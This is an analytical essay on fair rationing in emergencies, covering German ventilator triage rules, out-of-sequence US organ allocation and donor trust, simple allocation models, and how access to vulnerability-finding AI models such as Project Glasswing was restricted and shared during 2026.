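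No nationwide rule has replaced the law. Each state could pass its own, or the federal parliament could try to regulate the contracts between doctors and patients. In its April 2026 paper, *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, the Deutscher Behindertenrat was still asking the states to agree on uniform rules. Until they do, doctors largely rely again on the kind of professional recommendations that the court found inadequate in 2021.

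The council wants to restore the ban on taking ventilators away and to have trained patient advocates in hospitals. It would also go further than the old law by forbidding doctors to compare patients' chances of survival when each has a real chance of surviving with intensive care. The council doesn't explain how doctors should choose between these patients. If they drew lots, the outcome would be close to that of the lottery in the Rochester simulation, which saved about 17 fewer people per 1,000 than pure SOFA did. Some people would accept those additional deaths to keep prejudice out of the decision, but the states should discuss this openly before they adopt the rule.

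### What does not carry over to AI catastrophes

None of these studies concerns AI, and ventilator triage differs from most AI-driven catastrophes in ways that affect the results. Doctors know who their patients are, but a repair crew choosing between a waterworks and a hospital network doesn't know who will die if it chooses wrongly, and perhaps nobody will find out afterwards. Many residents would each face a small extra risk, so planners would first have to decide whether to judge people's claims to help by the risk each person faces or by who actually dies. Doctors can mostly ignore that question when comparing two patients who will both die without a ventilator.

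Doctors also have records of how similar patients fared. Herington and colleagues could compare rules because they knew what had happened to thousands of people on ventilators. Nobody has comparable records of towns that lost power and water in an AI-driven attack, so a score for ranking those towns would be largely guesswork. Hackers, unlike a virus, could also learn how an agency ranked its victims and mislead it by making a badly damaged network look almost repaired.

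Ventilator triage also distributes a single good, and a ventilator helps one patient whether or not the next patient has one. Emergency repairs often depend on each other. If three hospitals each need power, water and a working network before they can treat anyone, sending one repair crew to each might save nobody, while sending all three crews to one hospital could save hundreds of people. Planners can't account for this by ranking hospitals one at a time or by assigning each crew by a separate lottery, so a lottery would have to choose between whole packages of repairs.

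Some kinds of protective AI are easier to share than ventilators. If a model finds and fixes a flaw in one hospital's software, other hospitals with the same software can often install the fix at little extra cost. Fairness would then lead to few extra deaths or none, provided the other hospitals had staff to install it.

The ventilator studies apply most directly to an AI-assisted pandemic, in which hospitals might face the same choice, but doctors wouldn't know the survival odds at first. SOFA had been in use for more than 20 years when COVID arrived, and New York's rules were still wrong about patients who recovered slowly. With an engineered disease, a hospital could start by drawing lots among all patients with a realistic chance of survival, record what happened to them, and switch to a survival score only once the records showed that it would save more people.

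## Organ allocation and cooperation with rules seen as unfair

The supply of donor organs, unlike the number of ventilators in a hospital, can depend on what the public thinks of the allocation rule, because the public donates the organs. People who think the waiting list is rigged can decline to donate their own organs or those of a relative who has just died. A rule that makes the best use of each organ could therefore save fewer people than a fairer rule that brings in more organs, and the price of fairness would then be negative. Surveys and two national scandals give this idea limited support.

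### Fair rules, legitimate bodies and public belief

A rule's fairness is separate from the legitimacy of the body that made it. Germany's constitutional court, for example, rejected the triage law because of who had passed it, not because of its content.

People can also be mistaken about how a system allocates organs or whether its rules are public. In interviews with British kidney patients, *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation* found that 17 of the 22 who gave an opinion on the system's fairness thought it was fair. One man who had received a transplant suspected that somebody was making moral judgments about who got a kidney, and complained that "none of this is in the open", although the details were online.

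The best-known test of legitimacy in rationing comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, who developed it in the late 1990s with health insurers in mind. They doubted that people with different values would ever agree on principles precise enough to settle who gets what. So they asked what a process must be like for the losers to have reason to accept its results, and called their answer *accountability for reasonableness*. It has four conditions:

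1. Publicity: anyone can find out what the body decided and why.
2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet needs with limited resources.
3. Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the body can change it when new evidence or arguments come up.
4. Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

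A process could meet all four conditions and still produce an unfair rule. A board could publish the North-only plan, hear appeals against it and enforce it scrupulously. People in South would probably say that the number of units needed to protect them isn't a good enough reason to give them no chance. The relevance condition doesn't settle whether a fair-minded person would agree.

### How officials stopped following the list

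More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and about 13 die waiting each day. GAO's *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the system should work. When someone who can donate dies, one of 55 nonprofit procurement organisations enters the donor's details into a national computer system, which produces a ranked list of compatible patients. Patients tend to rank higher if they are sicker, have waited longer or are nearby. The organisation offers the organ to the hospital of the highest-ranked patient, which generally has an hour to reply. If it declines, the next hospital has 30 minutes. Hospitals often decline, and 20 refusals in a row could take ten and a half hours.

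*Allocation out of sequence* means departing from this order in a way national policy doesn't allow. *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a New York Times investigation that appeared in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes a Michigan teenager who had waited nearly ten years for a kidney and was first on the list for one that matched him. The kidney had been outside the donor's body for ten hours and could have lasted up to 48. The procurement organisation let an Illinois hospital give it to any patient it liked, and the hospital chose a man 3,557 places further down the list.

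Such "open offers" used to be rare. In 2020, regulators moved to grade procurement organisations and to drop the worst performers from 2026. The organisations recovered more organs from older and sicker donors and began to skip patients far more often. In the letter *AOOS Workgroup Update*, Wilkerson (2025), who heads the official group working on the problem, says skipping rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024. The figure for kidneys was higher, at 22.6% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, according to ConsultantLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*.

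The Times found that over five years more than 1,200 people died after they were near the top of a list for an organ and officials skipped them. This total isn't the number of lives lost to skipping, because some of their doctors would have turned the organ down, and the people who received the organs instead may be alive because of them. The figures for hearts are more worrying, because about 80% of donated hearts in recent years went to patients sick enough to be in hospital, but fewer than 40% did when officials skipped the list.

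Procurement organisations say they skip patients to keep organs from going to waste. Their association, AOPO, calls this "rescue pathway allocation". If they are right, they are giving up some fairness to save more lives, and *Fixing a Mismatch* argues that this makes moral sense for organs that are truly at risk. But 37% of the kidneys that went out of sequence in 2024 were of above-average quality. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, reports that organisations were also leaving the list much sooner, at a median position of 28, down from 393.

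The share of organs that nobody used rose as skipping increased. This is limited evidence that skipping fails to save organs, because there were also more organs from older and sicker donors, which hospitals are more likely to refuse. But organisations that ignore the list should be able to show that doing so saves organs, and their records make this impossible. Several employees told the Times that they entered an open offer in the system only if it had worked. As with New York's ventilator rule, patients lost their places without good evidence that more people survived.

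This system failed all four of Daniels and Sabin's conditions. At least 16 hospitals kept private "hot lists" of patients to call when an open offer came. One hospital said its list contained people who had agreed to accept lower-quality organs. That is a sensible reason to keep a list, but keeping it private failed the publicity condition, because patients who didn't know about the list couldn't ask to join it.

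Former employees of South Carolina's organ procurement organisation said managers had told them to make open offers to a list of preferred doctors when they were too busy to work through the official list. The organisation's chief executive said staff used the preferred list only for organs at risk of going to waste. A patient could accept losing a place to keep an organ from being wasted, but not because staff were busy, so the organisation failed on relevance if the former employees are right.

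An appeal could not help the Michigan teenager, because surgeons were already transplanting the kidney when the teenager's doctor found out about the open offer. Most patients never learn that they have been skipped. Enforcement was weakest of all. The oversight committee, made up largely of transplant doctors and procurement officials, closed more than 99.5% of cases without action, and in five years it never did more than send a notice.

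The federal government ordered a plan to fix the problem on 21 February 2025. In August it launched a public dashboard to show how often each organisation departs from the list, according to HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* puts the rate of departures at 15.2% in June 2025, down from 19% in 2024. In April 2026 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which writes the national rules, heard that skipping had fallen since 2025 and that closer oversight seemed to have changed behaviour (OPTN, 2026). The count relies on the codes that staff enter to explain each skip, and some employees have admitted entering false ones, so the real fall may be smaller.

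The network is also considering a separate, faster procedure for kidneys that are hard to place. This seems better than forbidding exceptions. Officials could still move quickly when an organ is about to go to waste, but patients would know the rule beforehand and auditors could check whether a kidney qualified for the faster procedure.

### Whether people who distrust the list refuse to donate

Boulware, Troll and colleagues (2007) surveyed 845 Americans for *Perceived Transparency and Fairness of the Organ Allocation System*. About 71% thought organ allocation was unfair or weren't sure, and 65% said they did not understand most of it.

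| View of organ allocation | Willing to donate |
|---|---|
| Fair | 68% |
| Unfair, or unsure | 54% |
| Greater understanding | 67% |
| Less understanding | 56% |

Gaps of 14 and 11 percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't show that a fairer system would bring in more organs. People who dislike the idea of donating may call the system unfair to justify themselves. Others may refuse to donate and doubt that the waiting list is fair because they distrust hospitals in general. The survey also grouped people who were sure that the system was unfair with people who had no idea, and it measured what people said they would do rather than whether they donated.

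Boulware and colleagues found that people with the worst opinion of organ allocation were more likely to believe that transplantation discriminates by race and income. Adjusting for these beliefs narrowed the gaps but didn't remove them. The adjustment is hard to interpret, because someone who thinks the system discriminates has good reason to call it unfair.

A more recent American survey concerns living donors, who usually give a kidney to someone they have chosen. *Factors Associated With Willingness to Become a Living Organ Donor* reports that 75% of people willing to donate thought the system distributed organs fairly, compared with 49% of those who weren't. But those willing to donate were also more likely to believe that minority patients had a lower chance of a transplant (52% against 42.5%), so people can see a specific injustice in the system and still be willing to donate.

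In Israel, Elalouf, Pliskin and Kogut (2020), in *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, asked 604 Jewish adults what should matter most in allocating kidneys. About 51% chose the greatest medical benefit and 21% chose waiting time. Respondents said they would be more willing to donate a relative's organs if the rules reflected their preferences. But 37% of them said they held a donor card, compared with 14% of Israeli adults, so either the sample was unusually willing to donate or some people wrongly said they held a card. The results also suggest that the public may not favour a fairness constraint. If people think the fair rule is the one that does the most good, a fairness floor could also reduce cooperation.

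### The American fall in donation in 2025

The number of deceased organ donors in the United States fell in 2025 for the first time in more than a decade. UNOS (2026), the nonprofit that long ran the transplant network, counted 16,550 deceased donors, 2.5% fewer than in 2024. Transplants still reached a record 49,064.

Most reports attribute the fall to something other than skipping, even though skipping became a national story early that year. Associated Press (2026) describes an analysis by the Kidney Transplant Collaborative, a group that promotes living donation, which traced the fall to reports that staff had prepared patients who still showed signs of life for organ retrieval. Staff stopped those retrievals, but the stories frightened people. After they appeared, withdrawals from the national donor registry rose by 700%, according to Center for Health Journalism's *Here’s who suffers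 most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists* (2026). In Texas, more than 4,200 people withdrew in one week of July.

Fear also explains the timing better than unfairness does. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that the number of kidneys recovered from deceased donors began to fall in June, months after the skipping story and in the same month as a Senate report on patient safety. An earlier case in Kentucky, in which a patient woke on the way to the operating room, had already led to about 170 withdrawals a day (CBS News) before most people had heard of skipping.

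Biziorek, Shami and colleagues found in *When Headlines Hurt* that internet searches about leaving the registry tended to jump when negative articles appeared. The articles dealt with both inequity and donor safety, so we can't tell from the study which one people were reacting to.

The withdrawals can't explain much of the fall. About 20,000 people reportedly left in July 2025, but well over 100 million Americans are registered, and very few of those who left would have died that year in a way that allowed donation. More of the fall probably came from families who refused, or from hospitals and procurement organisations that had become more careful. That extra care isn't a loss of cooperation. UNOS says only that the cause "needs to be better understood".

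Someone who fears that doctors will give up on them too early has a reason to leave the donor registry even if the waiting list is fair. The episode therefore shows that trust can affect the supply of organs, but it is poor evidence that unfair allocation drives donors away.

### The German waiting-list scandal of 2012

Germany is a better test because its scandal was about the waiting list itself. In the summer of 2012, the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that doctors had falsified data to get their own patients transplants sooner. *Impact of gender and professional education on attitudes towards financial incentives* says that a medical commission found breaches of the law at liver transplant clinics in Göttingen, Münster, Munich and Leipzig. According to the Associated Press's *Organ donations fall in Germany after scandal* (2013), the national transplant foundation said the scandal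 had "massively shaken" public faith.

*Effectiveness of Organ Donation Information Campaigns in Germany* gives 1,046 deceased donors for 2012, 12.8% fewer than in 2011, and 876 for 2013, a fall of 27% in two years. But the number had already dropped from 1,296 in 2010 to 1,200 in 2011, according to The Local, before the public knew of any manipulation. If it had kept falling at that rate, Germany would have had about 1,030 donors in 2013. The actual number was 15% lower, which is a fairer estimate of the scandal's possible effect than 27%, though one year's decline is very weak evidence of a trend.

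Surveys make even that estimate doubtful. According to *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals*, public support for donation stayed high and the number of people with donor cards almost doubled in a decade. The problem may have been in the hospitals. *Identification of patients at high risk for brain death* reports that between 2010 and 2015 the number of potential donors rose by 13.9%, while referrals to the procurement organisation fell by 18.7% and donations by 32.3%. The share of potential donors that hospitals referred therefore fell by about 29%, and the number of donations per referral fell by about 17%.

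The scandal may still have contributed to the decline. Doctors who had lost faith in the transplant clinics may have referred fewer patients, which a survey of the public would not show. Families may also refuse more often than the official figures suggest. The procurement organisation put refusals at just under 19% in 2021, but it counted only patients with confirmed brain death. *How Large is the Potential of Brain Dead Donors* found refusals in 63% of the cases it studied at seven university hospitals. The president of the German Medical Association called the scandal only one reason for the decline and named poor funding as another, which seems about right.

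### How much cooperation a planner can afford to lose

In the two-district example, suppose that the 600 units come from volunteers, and that the North-only rule drives away a share *s* of the supply. The rule then saves

600(1 − *s*)

people. A 25% floor that keeps the whole supply saves 500. The two are equal when *s* is one sixth, or about 17%, and if the North-only rule loses any more than that, the floor saves more people. For a floor of *f*, the break-even loss is 2*f*/3.

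| Floor | Saved with the full supply | Break-even loss under North-only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 560 | 6.7% |
| 25% | 500 | 16.7% |
| 50% | 400 | 33.3% |

If all 800 people contribute equally, South provides 150 of the 600 units. The North-only rule reaches the break-even point for a 25% floor when it loses 100 units, which would require two thirds of the people in South to stop contributing. That is plausible, since they get nothing in return under the rule.

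People in North might object to the floor as well. If the floor reduces the supply by a share *t* but South keeps its guarantee, the floor saves 500 − 600*t* people, which is more than under the North-only rule only if *s* exceeds *t* by more than one sixth. Even if everyone in South withdrew under the North-only rule, the floor would save more people only if fewer than one in nine people in North withdrew because of it.

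The evidence from organ donation suggests that losses of one sixth are possible but not common. The American fall of 2.5% is much smaller, and unfairness may have had little to do with it. The German shortfall of 15% against the earlier trend comes close, if the scandal caused all of it. In the survey by Boulware and colleagues, the two groups together average about 58% willing to donate. If beliefs about fairness explained the whole gap between the groups, and everyone came to think allocation unfair or doubtful, willingness would drop to 54%, a relative loss of 7%.

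A loss of 7% wouldn't justify a 25% floor by itself, but it would greatly reduce the number of lives lost by adopting one. The North-only rule would save 558 people instead of 600, so the floor would save 58 fewer people than that rule, not 100 fewer. Planners who leave cooperation out of the calculation will tend to overestimate how many lives would be lost by choosing a fairer rule.

They should also ask when people will learn about the rule. If the units are already in a warehouse on the day of the attack, nobody can withdraw them, and *s* is zero. The loss comes before the next attack, when the government asks South to contribute again.

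### Which defences need volunteers

The studies of organ donation don't mention AI, so they apply to AI-driven catastrophes only by analogy. The analogy works best for defences that depend on things people can quietly stop doing.

Reporting software flaws is one form of voluntary cooperation. An engineer at a small waterworks who finds a flaw can tell the maker, keep quiet or sell it. If the agency that collects such reports always sends its repair crews elsewhere, the engineer has less reason to report the flaw. In the two-district example, the loss is proportional to the drop in cooperation, but here it may not be. One unreported flaw could expose every waterworks that uses the same software, or it could make no difference because somebody else reports it the next day.

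Emergency orders also depend on voluntary cooperation, because police can't check every house. A government might tell people to stay at home during an AI-assisted pandemic, or to save water or disconnect their equipment during a cyberattack. People who believe that the vaccine or the repair crew will never reach them may well ignore the orders and look after themselves.

International agreements depend on consent even more, because a state can refuse to join. In 2007, for example, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with the World Health Organization's laboratories, complaining that companies in rich countries used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which manufacturers that receive samples promise some vaccines or other benefits in return. This is better evidence for the cooperation argument than anything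 from organ donation, because the government said why it was withdrawing and the remedy was a fairer share of the benefits. An agreement to restrict dangerous AI systems could draw the same complaint if only a few members had access to protective AI.

Other defences need hardly any goodwill from the people they leave out. A software company can install a repair automatically on its customers' machines, an AI developer can block dangerous requests to its own model, and a government can stock a refuge with supplies it has already bought. *s* is close to zero for these defences in the short run, though taxpayers who never benefit may eventually vote against the budget. The case for using them fairly therefore needs an argument other than the need for cooperation.

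### People who cannot withdraw anything

Some readers will object that, in this argument, fairness is only a means to an end. If South gets protection only because its residents might otherwise stop helping, they are protected because they have bargaining power, without having any claim to protection.

The objection correctly identifies what the cooperation argument leaves out. Bedridden people in South have as strong a claim to protection as their neighbours, but they contribute no units, so a planner loses none by abandoning them. The argument also depends on whether people believe the rules are fair, not on whether the rules are fair. The hot lists did not reduce donations as long as nobody knew about them, so an official who valued fairness only as a way to maintain supply could have solved the problem by hiding the lists better.

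Laura Field's husband was tenth on the list for a liver in 2023 when officials skipped him, and he died two months later. She told the Times that he hadn't been entitled to the organ but had deserved a fair shot. Her complaint doesn't depend on how many people later left the registry.

But the cooperation argument can supplement arguments from claims. It corrects the estimate of how many fewer lives are saved under a fairness constraint, which matters to everyone in the dispute, including people who think South has a claim whatever its residents do. A planner could publish two estimates of the lives saved by each plan, one that assumes full cooperation and one that allows for people withdrawing. If a floor saves more people on the second estimate, even someone who cares only about the total number of survivors should choose it. If it doesn't, the planner still has to decide how many fewer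 survivors to accept in order to meet South's claim.

Direct rewards for cooperation raise a similar question. Israel gives patients extra priority for a transplant if they signed a donor card at least three years before joining the waiting list, and more if they agreed to donate a dead relative's organs. One can defend this as an incentive or as fair treatment of people who were willing to give. The public seems unsure about the second defence, since 44% of people surveyed by Elalouf and colleagues ranked donor status as the least important criterion. But when respondents were asked to choose between a 40-year-old with a card and a 20-year-old without one, 36% preferred the card holder and 20% the younger patient. If a government gave priority in an emergency to towns that had reported flaws or lent repair crews, it would face the same doubts, and it would have to make an exception for towns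 too poor to have crews to lend.

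## Uneven access to protective AI

A town that can't afford its own repair crew probably also can't meet the security requirements that AI developers set for using their strongest models. In 2026 the American company Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. At first it let only about 50 organisations use the model, so many of those with the weakest defences had to wait. Restricting such a model can still save lives if it keeps attackers from using it, and people without access may benefit when the flaws it finds are fixed.

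### Project Glasswing from April to November 2026

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to members of its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone may use and change and volunteers often maintain.

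By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

In August, Anthropic began letting business customers use its newer model, Mythos 5, to scan their own code and suggest repairs. They couldn't access the model directly or give it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

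On 6 October the company merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security teams. The new programme has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Defensive work, such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also authorised attacks that test a system's defences |
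| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government | Also tests of safety-critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |

Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic extended access to vetted security teams in the US public sector through a cloud service operated by US citizens (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026)).

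Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, says that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. The company thinks the true effect is at least five times as large, because it surveyed only some of its partners. However, these figures don't show how many flaws were repaired. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The surge of attacks that overwhelmed incident responders came later that month.

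Other developers have also restricted access. OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised security model, with selected users, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of these schemes, explains that Google gave defenders chosen for its Fairwind Program access to Gemini 4 Argon before general release. This gives them a head start, whereas Anthropic's public models still block most security work after release. A head start is easier to justify to people outside the group because it ends, but it gives less protection against misuse unless the public version has strong safeguards of its own.

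### How Anthropic chooses its partners

In June, Anthropic said that a successful attack on each new partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many maintain software that numerous other organisations use.

This is close to a rule of saving the most people, and like that rule it disadvantages smaller groups. Only about 16 countries have more than 100 million inhabitants, so even an attack on Kenya's entire power grid could not directly affect that many people. The figure describes most partners and isn't a cutoff, but a company that looks for such large effects will tend to choose global software firms over national utilities, and national utilities over rural hospitals. As with South, the same people can come last every time even if nobody dislikes them.

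Outsiders could not easily check Anthropic's choice of new partners, because the company named neither them nor their countries (ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*). However, the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)). Analytics Insight lists Samsung and two other large South Korean companies, and adds that the members came from countries that work closely with the United States.

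Anthropic has a good reason to keep secret who has the model, since attackers would like to know. It could still publish how it ranks applicants, how many it rejects and how they can appeal, without naming anyone. The June announcement includes none of this, so a water company that was not given access could not tell whether it had failed a security test or served too few people. The October tiers are an improvement because the rules on who may apply for what are public.

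### The argument for restricting access

The best argument for restriction says that it also helps people who never get the model:

1. The ability to find a flaw and repair it is also the ability to find a flaw and exploit it.
2. Vetting users keeps the model away from many people who would misuse it.
3. Repairs to shared software protect people who never had access to the model.
4. So giving the model to vetted organisations that maintain shared software protects more people than giving it to everyone or to nobody.

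If this is right, a clinic that Anthropic would never give access to Mythos still benefits when Microsoft uses Mythos to fix security flaws in Windows. The clinic may even be safer than it would be if everyone, including the clinic, had access.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use", which is hard to dispute as a description of the model's abilities. But a user doesn't need all of those abilities. Someone who receives only a finished repair can't ask the model to write an attack, which is why Anthropic considered the August scheme much less risky than direct access. Dual use is therefore a good reason to restrict what people can ask a model, but a weaker reason to deny them the results.

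But even a software repair can help attackers. They can compare a program before and after an update, work out what changed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Protecting some people this way increases the danger to others, at least until they install it too.

Vetting very probably reduces misuse, because most criminals would rather use another tool than submit to an identity check. How much this helps defenders depends on how good the other tools are. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and the October hackers were already doing serious damage with freely available tools. Vetting therefore gives defenders time, and the benefit depends on how many repairs people install before criminals can get comparable models elsewhere.

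### How quickly repairs reach small organisations

The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how slowly people can install even a free security fix. Microsoft released the fix for supported versions of Windows on 14 March. In April, hackers published an attack tool stolen from America's National Security Agency, and on 12 May WannaCry used it to spread around the world, locking people's files and demanding payment. *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital and other health service trusts. Most of the infected NHS computers ran a version of Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

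This happened in a rich country whose national health service had warned its hospitals to install the update. A clinic in a poor country may have no security staff, an unreliable internet connection, and machines so old that the manufacturer no longer updates them.

A simple model shows why the delay matters. If an organisation's type takes *h* weeks to halve the number still exposed, the share exposed after *t* weeks is

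2^(−*t*/*h*).

Suppose large organisations halve their exposure every week and small ones every 13 weeks.

| Time attackers need after the repair appears | Large organisations still exposed | Small organisations still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 6% | 81% |
| Three days | 74% | 98% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern would hold for many other rates. Publishing a repair protects nearly all large organisations and few small ones when attackers are slow. If AI makes attackers fast, publication protects hardly anyone in time, and the main benefit goes to those who install the repair before it becomes public. A cloud company can do that on its own servers, which also protects small customers who rent space there but does not help a waterworks with a 20-year-old pump controller.

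Some software isn't shared. If a local contractor wrote a country's benefits system, repairs by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation won't fix its flaws, so its maintainers need someone to scan that system's code. They could buy a scan, if they can afford it, or ask a charity for one. Anthropic's free scanning service, launched in October, is for open-source projects.

The company wrote in June that the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws, which suggests it understands that finding them is no longer the main difficulty. The bottleneck affects the two districts differently. Suppose that of the 1 unit it costs to protect each person in North, half goes to finding flaws and half to installing repairs, while in South 1 of the 3 units goes to finding and 2 to installing. If AI makes finding flaws free, protection costs 0.5 units per person in North and 2 in South. South then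 costs four times as much per person as North, up from three, but the same 600 units protect everyone in North with 300 left over, enough for 150 people in South.

South can gain a lot from a technology that widens the gap in costs, as long as attacks don't increase too. If they do, North will need more units and there may be none left for South. The surest way to help South would be to pay for people to install repairs. Claims that shared repairs protect everyone should therefore include figures on who has installed them.

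### Promote, manage or deny

Giving defenders better access to AI than attackers is called *differential access*. A 2025 framework for AI developers describes three levels of it and recommends tighter limits for models with more dangerous abilities.

*Promote access* suits models that add little to what attackers can already do. The developer releases them openly and may also pay or train defenders to use them. *Manage access* suits riskier models. A few trusted organisations get nearly full use of the model, others get part of it, and the public gets a version that refuses dangerous requests. *Deny by default* is for models that could, for example, give a small criminal gang the abilities of a government's hackers. Only a handful of defenders may use them, under close watch. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments may use them. Even then, developers following the framework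 should look for ways to help other defenders.

By these definitions, Glasswing began close to deny by default, and Anthropic's October tiers are a form of managed access.

The framework ranks defenders by how much depends on them and by how well they could use the model and keep it safe. A large software supplier does well on both. A small water utility may have 50,000 people depending on it and only one overworked technician. Its lack of staff is both why it needs help and why it does badly on security. American officials call such organisations "target rich, cyber poor". Since the framework generally requires more capable defenders as models become more dangerous, these organisations will be last to get the models that would help them most. The framework includes a warning that restricted access may widen existing inequalities.

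A technician at the utility might find this insulting, but lowering the security requirements would be a poor answer, because if criminals stole the utility's login, other small utilities would be among the obvious targets. It would be better to share the model's benefits without sharing access to it. A vetted firm could run the model for 500 utilities, or a government could test their defences and send a crew to fix any weaknesses it found. The framework proposes several such schemes, including one in which a government keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences.

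Such services would let a developer guarantee a minimum level of protection without weakening its own security. For example, every hospital and waterworks could get one scan a year and help with its most serious flaw. This might cause few additional deaths, since another scan is fairly cheap, but somebody would have to pay for the crews.

### Protecting people who protect others

Giving the model first to organisations that maintain shared software follows the more general rule that people who will protect others should get protection first. Pittsburgh's hospitals gave essential workers better odds of getting remdesivir mainly for this reason.

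Suppose that in the two-district example, some people in South are nurses or repair workers who would save others if they survived the attack. Protecting one of these responders takes 3 units, which could protect three people in North instead. If the responder then saves *r* others, protecting the responder saves 1 + *r* lives, which is more than three if *r* is more than 2. More generally, if protecting a responder takes *c* units, it saves more lives than using those units in North if *r* is more than *c* − 1.

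With 20 responders in South, the planner would spend 60 units on them and protect 540 people in North with the rest.

| Others saved by each responder | Saved in North | Saved in South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | 20 | 560 |
| 1 | 540 | 40 | 580 |
| 2 | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| 5 | 540 | 120 | 660 |

If each responder saves five others, a planner who cares only about the number of survivors will protect people in South, and 100 of South's ordinary residents will also survive.

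It is easy to overestimate *r*. A responder who could save five people but has only a 30% chance of reaching them saves 1.5 on average, which isn't enough. If two nurses would treat the same five patients, counting all five for each nurse would be double counting. And if nurses from North, who are already safe, could drive to South after the attack, there would be less reason to spend 3 units on each nurse in South.

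COVID vaccination is the best-known example of giving priority to people who protect others. On 1 December 2020, an American advisory committee voted 13 to 1 to offer the first doses to health workers and residents of care homes. Health workers met infected people every day, and a hospital whose nurses are ill can't treat its patients. Emanuel and colleagues had made a similar argument in the spring, adding that such workers are hard to replace. The case was weaker for ventilators. New York's guidelines ruled out giving health workers priority for them, partly because a nurse who needs a ventilator is unlikely to be back at work before the crisis ends. Priority for protectors makes most sense when the protection arrives early enough for them to keep working.

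Priority meant for essential workers can easily go to well-connected people instead. When Stanford's hospital system allocated its first 5,000 COVID vaccine doses in December 2020, its formula selected only seven of more than 1,300 resident doctors, many of whom treated COVID patients, while some senior staff who worked from home were included. The cause there seems to have been a badly designed formula, but elsewhere people plainly used their connections. In January 2021, a hospital near Seattle invited about 110 donors, each of whom had given more than $10,000, to book vaccinations. The next month, the public in Peru learned that nearly 500 people, including a former president and two ministers, had secretly received doses.

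Glasswing invites the same suspicion. At least four of its 11 outside launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Any sensible list of organisations that maintain the world's software would include these four, so their selection doesn't show favouritism. But because of these ties, Anthropic has more to prove about its less obvious choices. It could ask members how many outside organisations have installed their repairs, and give a member's place to another organisation if the member uses the model only to protect itself. A bank that guards only its own accounts may be important, but it doesn't protect others in the way that justifies priority.

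### The American order of 12 June

The US government also decided who could use Anthropic's models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own staff. Fable 5, the public version with security work blocked, had been available for barely a week. Yasmine Abdillahi, who describes the episode in an article for the Atlantic Council, says the order came without warning and gave no date for restoring access.

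Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, including Americans, which was a clear case of levelling down. It may have gone further than the order did because a company can't easily establish the nationality of everyone who uses an account.

According to Anthropic, the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company called this a "misunderstanding" and said that applying the same standard elsewhere would stop nearly all releases of advanced models. Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of its models, and the Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk.

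Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that by 27 June the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations. The government withdrew the order on 30 June (1 July in Abdillahi's account). Few institutions had come to depend on the models yet, so the interruption probably did little direct harm. A similar order could do a great deal of harm if it came during a wave of attacks, after hospitals had built their defences around one model.

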